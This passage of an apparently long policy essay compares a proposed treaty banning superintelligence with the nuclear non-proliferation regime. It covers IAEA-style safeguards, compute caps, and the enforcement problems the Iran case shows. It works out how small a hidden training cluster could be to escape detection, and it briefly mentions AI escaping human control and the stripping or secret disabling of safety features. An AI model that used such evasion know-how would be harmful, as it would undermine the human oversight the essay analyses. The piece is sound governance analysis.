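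Political support for the NPT is also weakening. The members' five-yearly review ended on 22 May without an agreed document for the third time in a row, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The main obstacle was a sentence about Iran's nuclear programme, according to Flatoff and Kimball (2026) in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. The final draft also dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons, apparently because Russia objected. The great powers enforced the system together for decades, but now they can't agree on what to say about its worst violator. The members' legal duties have not changed, however, and no new nuclear state has appeared since 2006.

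### How much time did the treaty buy?

Many advocates would accept a treaty that only delayed superintelligence, because they want researchers to have time to learn how to control it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute that published the draft by Scher and colleagues, argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that nonproliferation greatly slowed the spread of the bomb without the global tyranny that some people in the 1940s and 1950s had thought necessary. Others point to North Korea, whose government badly wanted a bomb but first tested one almost 21 years after joining the NPT.

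That figure overstates the delay. Full inspections did not begin until 1992, and the CIA estimated that North Korea may have had a weapon within about eight years of joining the treaty. The clearest delay is the freeze on its plutonium programme from 1994 to 2002. The freeze came from a separate deal with the United States, though that deal would have been less likely if inspectors had not found the missing plutonium. North Korea tested a bomb less than four years after leaving the treaty.

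Eight years would still be a lot of time for AI safety research, but algorithms would keep improving. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 6,500-fold in that time. The amount of plutonium in a bomb did not fall comparably. The delay would therefore depend heavily on whether the draft's ban on research into better algorithms worked, and the nuclear cases offer little evidence on that.

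### Few and zero

Skeptics also argue that the NPT succeeded because it required so little of the five recognised powers. Article VI has not led them to abolish their weapons, and Flatoff and Kimball report that the five worked together at the 2026 conference to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft.

A treaty that bans nuclear weapons entirely is much harder to keep than one that limits them, because cheating gives a larger advantage. Suppose two countries agree to a limit of 1,000 warheads each, and one secretly builds 800 more. Its rival can still destroy it in return, so the extra warheads add little. If the limit is zero and it secretly builds the same 800, it can threaten a rival that has no way to retaliate. Inspections also have to be much better, because missing a few dozen warheads would do little harm at a limit of 1,000, but missing even ten would matter at zero.

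The example may overstate the value of a nuclear monopoly. The American monopoly did not stop Stalin from building a bomb or tightening his hold on Eastern Europe, though the American arsenal was very small at first. Still, the logic is sound, and it applies to a ban on superintelligence, where the limit is zero and one successful violation could be fatal.

Advocates reply that states can control their warheads, while an uncontrollable AI would kill everyone, including the people who built it. Every government therefore benefits if nobody, including itself, builds one. The economic temptation to build a banned system may also be smaller than it looks, because a country could hardly use one throughout its economy without anyone noticing.

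This is a good answer if governments believe that the AI would be uncontrollable. A government that expected to control the AI would see it as much closer to the 800 secret warheads. So the dispute is partly about what leaders will believe about AI, and we can't learn that from the history of the NPT.

### Force against countries that never signed

If one violation could be fatal, a treaty also has to deal with countries that refuse to join. In a 2023 article for TIME, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of AI chips, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In 2026 he explained that he meant conventional force by governments, as a last resort after diplomacy failed. He wants governments to announce the rule clearly in advance so that everyone can avoid being attacked.

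The nuclear record offers no precedent for the great powers jointly using force against a country because it stayed out of a treaty. The United States accommodated Israel and eventually rewarded India. It punished Pakistan or gave it aid depending on events in Afghanistan. It considered bombing North Korea, then bargained with it. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and Israel and the United States have attacked Iran, but all three countries attacked were members of the NPT.

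Yudkowsky's proposal, like the draft treaty's Protective Actions, is hard to reconcile with the consent rule. The UN Security Council offers a legal way around this, because it can authorise force against any country it finds to be a threat to peace, whatever treaties that country has signed. But the United States and China, the countries most likely to build superintelligence, are permanent members and could veto any authorisation of force against themselves.

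The credibility of the threat to use force is a bigger problem. The United States made exceptions for Israel, India and Pakistan because it wanted something else from them more than it wanted nonproliferation. Governments enforcing a compute treaty would face the same temptation whenever an ally or a useful partner built a forbidden data centre. Yudkowsky's answer is that the great powers would have to fear superintelligence more than they fear using force, and make sure everyone knows it. That is consistent, but the threat would then work only if governments were far more frightened of AI than they were of another country getting the bomb.

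He applies the rule even to North Korea. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he would want the United States and China to tell it to shut the site down, and to threaten to destroy the site with conventional weapons if it refused. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, since that would be suicidal.

A little evidence supports his view. In May 2025, during a brief conflict, India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, and SIPRI notes that both countries took steps to avoid escalation. But India was not demanding that Pakistan give up anything permanently. North Korea might see an ultimatum from both Washington and Beijing as the start of an attempt to disarm it, and testing its response would be much more dangerous.

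## Can chips be inspected and withheld like nuclear material?

Governments can't threaten a forbidden data centre they don't know about, so a compute treaty would need inspectors. Many proposals model them on the IAEA's. Whether that model fits depends on what nuclear inspectors do and how closely chips resemble uranium and plutonium.

### How safeguards work

A state under safeguards first declares its nuclear material and the design of each facility that handles it. The IAEA then checks the declaration roughly as an auditor checks a company's books. Inspectors compare a plant's records with the government's reports. They also count fuel rods and containers and take their own measurements to see whether anything is missing, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Between visits, the agency relies on cameras and tamper-proof seals. Routine inspections, some of them unannounced, cover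 only the points in a plant through which nuclear material should flow, according to the IAEA.

How often nuclear material is inspected depends on how quickly someone could turn it into a bomb. IAEA training slides give the goal for detecting a diversion as one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is ready to use, three months if it is still in spent fuel, and one year for material that needs further enrichment or time in a reactor.

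IAEA inspectors look for the loss of a "significant quantity", which is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that this is roughly the amount at which the agency can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing, and not the minimum a bomb needs. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often. Moore describes the agency as chronically underfunded, so the figure partly reflects what governments will pay for.

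Nuclear accounting is also imprecise when the material is a powder or a liquid. Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, and a 1% measurement error there would come to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Chips are easier to count because they are solid objects that can carry serial numbers.

A bigger weakness was that inspectors could only check what a state had declared. Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and the IAEA regularly visited its declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium, partly at a complex they already knew. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it. Those states report on everything from uranium mines to waste, including research and the manufacture of sensitive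 equipment. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with two hours' notice, and can take samples elsewhere to look for traces of undeclared work.

### The "IAEA for AI"

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence. Under their proposal, projects above a certain level of capability or compute would face inspections, audits and limits on deployment. The next month, UN Secretary-General Guterres said he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, though only member states could create one.

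Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, also likes the idea. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, he says such an agency would need access to chip supply chains and large data centres, and enough credibility that nearly everyone accepted its findings. He thinks compute is easier to monitor than nuclear technology because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines TSMC depends on.

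Critics answer that AI is software. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that it is fairly easy to notice reactors, centrifuges and scientists moving across a border, while almost nothing can stop a model from spreading once a developer has released it. Users can also cheaply strip out its safety training. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) adds that AI has no input that governments can withhold the way they can plutonium.

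The usual reply is that training a model is a physical process, even if the result is software. Belfield estimates that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. He also finds the chip supply chain more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Klyman and Piliero concede that chips are a finite physical input that governments can control.

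These numbers show how few companies would have to cooperate. Once a country has been cut off, though, what matters is how long it would take to build its own industry, and the numbers don't measure that. Belfield's argument also covers only the making of new models and includes no way to recover one that people have already copied.

Another objection, that private firms lead the field, is weaker than it sounds because international inspections already cover private companies. In 2023 firms built 51 notable machine learning models and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero. But private companies also own many of the plants that the IAEA inspects, and international inspectors visit private chemical factories. In both cases the state signs the agreement and makes its companies comply. Companies would still lobby hard against a treaty that stopped them from training their best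 products.

States also disagree about the risk. In *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (2024), Wasil notes that experts still argue over whether and when AI could cause a catastrophe. Brundage replies that almost nobody wants AI to escape human control or help people make biological weapons, so governments could start with minimum standards against those. Such rules would fall well short of a ban on large training runs, and he admits they might cover only the most egregious risks.

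### Telling dangerous uses from harmless ones

A more serious objection is that civilian and military uses of AI are hard to separate. Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear technology has a clear division between the two, because a power station needs neither bomb-grade uranium nor separated plutonium. The same AI model, by contrast, could help a chemist design a drug or a terrorist make a nerve agent.

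But they overstate how clear the line is between civilian and military nuclear material. France separates plutonium for civilian fuel, and some research reactors run on highly enriched uranium. Enriching natural uranium to the 4.5% that a power reactor might use takes well over half the work of enriching it to 90% for a bomb. Governments had to negotiate where to draw the line. In *Being Nuclear* (2012), the historian Gabrielle Hecht describes long disputes over whether uranium ore should count as nuclear. So a blurry boundary doesn't make a treaty impossible, although nuclear diplomats could at least argue about physical quantities, such as the percentage of enrichment.

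Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, offer a more careful test in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They ask how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. A little monitoring is enough when the uses are easy to tell apart. Otherwise, inspectors need to see much more, which is tolerable only if the technology is isolated enough that they won't learn other secrets. Agreement is least likely when the uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is deeply integrated.

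AI in general seems to fall into that worst category. A compute cap partly avoids the problem, because an inspector would only have to check how much computation went into a model, not judge what the model is for. But the data centre under inspection might also serve banks, hospitals and an army, so the 1946 conflict between transparency and security would return. One possible solution, which Belfield takes from the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, is to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was computing. This would be much less intrusive than a nuclear inspection, though it works only on chips the auditor knows about.

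### How many chips make a significant quantity?

A hidden cluster is dangerous if it can finish a forbidden training run before anyone finds it. The time it needs is the number of operations in the run divided by the cluster's total speed, which is the number of chips times the speed of each. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, and 40% of that is a reasonable rate in practice, so each chip contributes about 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

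At that rate, 16 chips would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins in the draft by Scher and colleagues, and about five years to perform 10^24, where the draft's ban begins. (Scher and colleagues give shorter times because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster.) About 1,000 chips would reach 10^24 in a month.

A thousand H100s are therefore a rough counterpart to 8 kg of separated plutonium, which the IAEA also tries to check monthly. The chips would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices. But the comparison holds only for a given period, because 500 chips could do the same work in two months instead of one, whereas 4 kg of plutonium remains half a significant quantity however long its owner waits. Chips are also reusable, so the same cluster could do another run the next month.

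How easily violations could be detected depends heavily on the size of the cap. A run of 10^26 FLOP, where Belfield's regulation would start, would take about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days, and a site that large is hard to hide. A cluster of 1,000 draws only around 1.4 megawatts, which an ordinary commercial building could use. The largest training runs are highly visible, as Belfield says, but that doesn't help much with enforcing a ban that starts a hundred times lower.

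Better algorithms make the problem worse every year. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, the number of chips an inspector has to find would shrink like this:

| Years after the cap is set | FLOP needed for the same capability | H100s needed to finish in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 960 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 320 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 110 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 36 |
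| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 12 |

By the fourth year, the cluster would have fewer than the 16 chips the draft lets anyone own without registering. Governments could keep lowering the cap, but they would soon be regulating small businesses and universities. Slower progress in algorithms would only postpone the problem.

### Smuggling, Chinese chips and copied models

Existing US export controls give some idea of how hard it is to withhold chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. A cluster of 1,000 chips would need less than 1% of the median estimate. However, China wanted the chips and had little reason to help enforce the US controls. If China signed a treaty, it would be expected to look for smuggled chips too.

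China's own chip production raises a similar question. AI Frontiers argues that Chinese companies could eventually match foreign chipmakers. McGuire estimates that they are still far behind, with about 2% of American output. But American firms sell the equivalent of millions of H100s a year, so even 2% would be enough for many clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents. If China joined a treaty, inspectors could visit its factories. Belfield's agreement would probably leave China out, so those factories could supply chips outside the controls.

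Neither kind of treaty could recall models that people have already downloaded. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculates that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best closed ones. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Belfield would let companies keep training more powerful models, so his agency would also have to control the models' release and protect them from theft. He noted in 2024 that no AI company's security was likely to stop criminal gangs or insiders.

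A ban on large training runs would do better here, because nobody would be making new models above the limit for others to copy. Today's models would still be in circulation. The draft by Scher and colleagues forbids training them further with more than 10^23 FLOP, but 16 unregistered chips could perform that much computation in about six months.

### When inspectors report a breach

Even with perfect inspections, governments would still have to decide how to respond to the results. The IAEA can't punish a state, but its board can find it in breach and report it to the UN Security Council. Wasil argues that enforcement then depends on what the great powers want.

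Two of Wasil's cases concern the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors can demand entry to a suspicious site at 12 hours' notice. In 2021 its members suspended some of Syria's rights after investigators found that Syria had used chemical weapons, but Russia protected Syria from tougher measures in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian troops had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Wasil reports that Russia faced American sanctions but no official OPCW investigation. A compute treaty would be similarly hard to enforce against the United States or China.

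His third case is Iran, where inspectors were much more successful at establishing the facts. An exiled opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites in 2002. The IAEA investigated, its board found Iran in breach in 2005, and Security Council sanctions followed. Under a 2015 deal, Iran accepted extensive inspections and limits that would have kept it about a year from having enough material for a bomb. The United States left the deal in 2018, although inspectors had been reporting that Iran was complying. Iran later exceeded the limits and reduced the inspectors' access. Wasil wrote in November 2024 that the deal had not fully dissolved, but UN sanctions returned in September 2025.

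On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in breach, this time for not explaining traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). They also left inspectors unable to account for 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. That stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities, and the IAEA's guidelines call for checking such material every month.

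The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Strikes during that war also hit nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. In November Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The agency does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that its inspectors were due to visit on the day the 2025 strikes began. In the latest quarter the agency inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

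Iranian politicians are debating whether to stay in the NPT, as Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported on 13 November. Ten days later, the head of parliament's national security committee, Ebrahim Azizi, said that withdrawal bills were ready and that members would pass them urgently if the country's leadership decided to leave, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Парламент Ирана готов в экстренном порядке принять закон о выходе из договора* (2026). The foreign ministry said that the treaty still applied to Iran as long as it was a member. Iran has also told the IAEA that it intends to resume full safeguards when conditions permit. Iran has not left the treaty, as North Korea did, but it has shown that a member can stop most inspections without leaving.

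Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, although both countries belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iraq had declared its reactor to the IAEA, but Syria had not. Some historians think the attack on Osirak pushed Iraq from a reactor that inspectors could monitor to a secret enrichment programme that they missed until 1991. A strike on a data centre could similarly push AI development into secrecy, and it would not destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere.

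During the bombing of Iran in June 2025, Brundage concluded more narrowly that the IAEA's main findings about Iran did not settle what states should do, even though hardly anyone doubted them. He thinks the 2015 deal might have prevented the crisis if it had survived, so he is not dismissing inspections. But the United States and Israel still seemed to disagree about whether Iran had decided to build a bomb, and inspectors can measure uranium more easily than they can determine intentions. An AI agency would have the same trouble finding out whether a company had secretly switched off an important safety feature.

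An AI treaty might also leave governments less time to respond to a violation. The 2015 deal was meant to give diplomats about a year to respond if Iran began making material for a bomb. Brundage thinks some dangerous steps in AI might take months, but others could take hours or minutes. He hopes trustworthy AI systems could help with the auditing, though nobody yet knows how well that would work. Faster auditing would not make governments decide faster. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could finish its run in a month, while the IAEA's board took about three years to find Iran in breach after the revelations of 2002.
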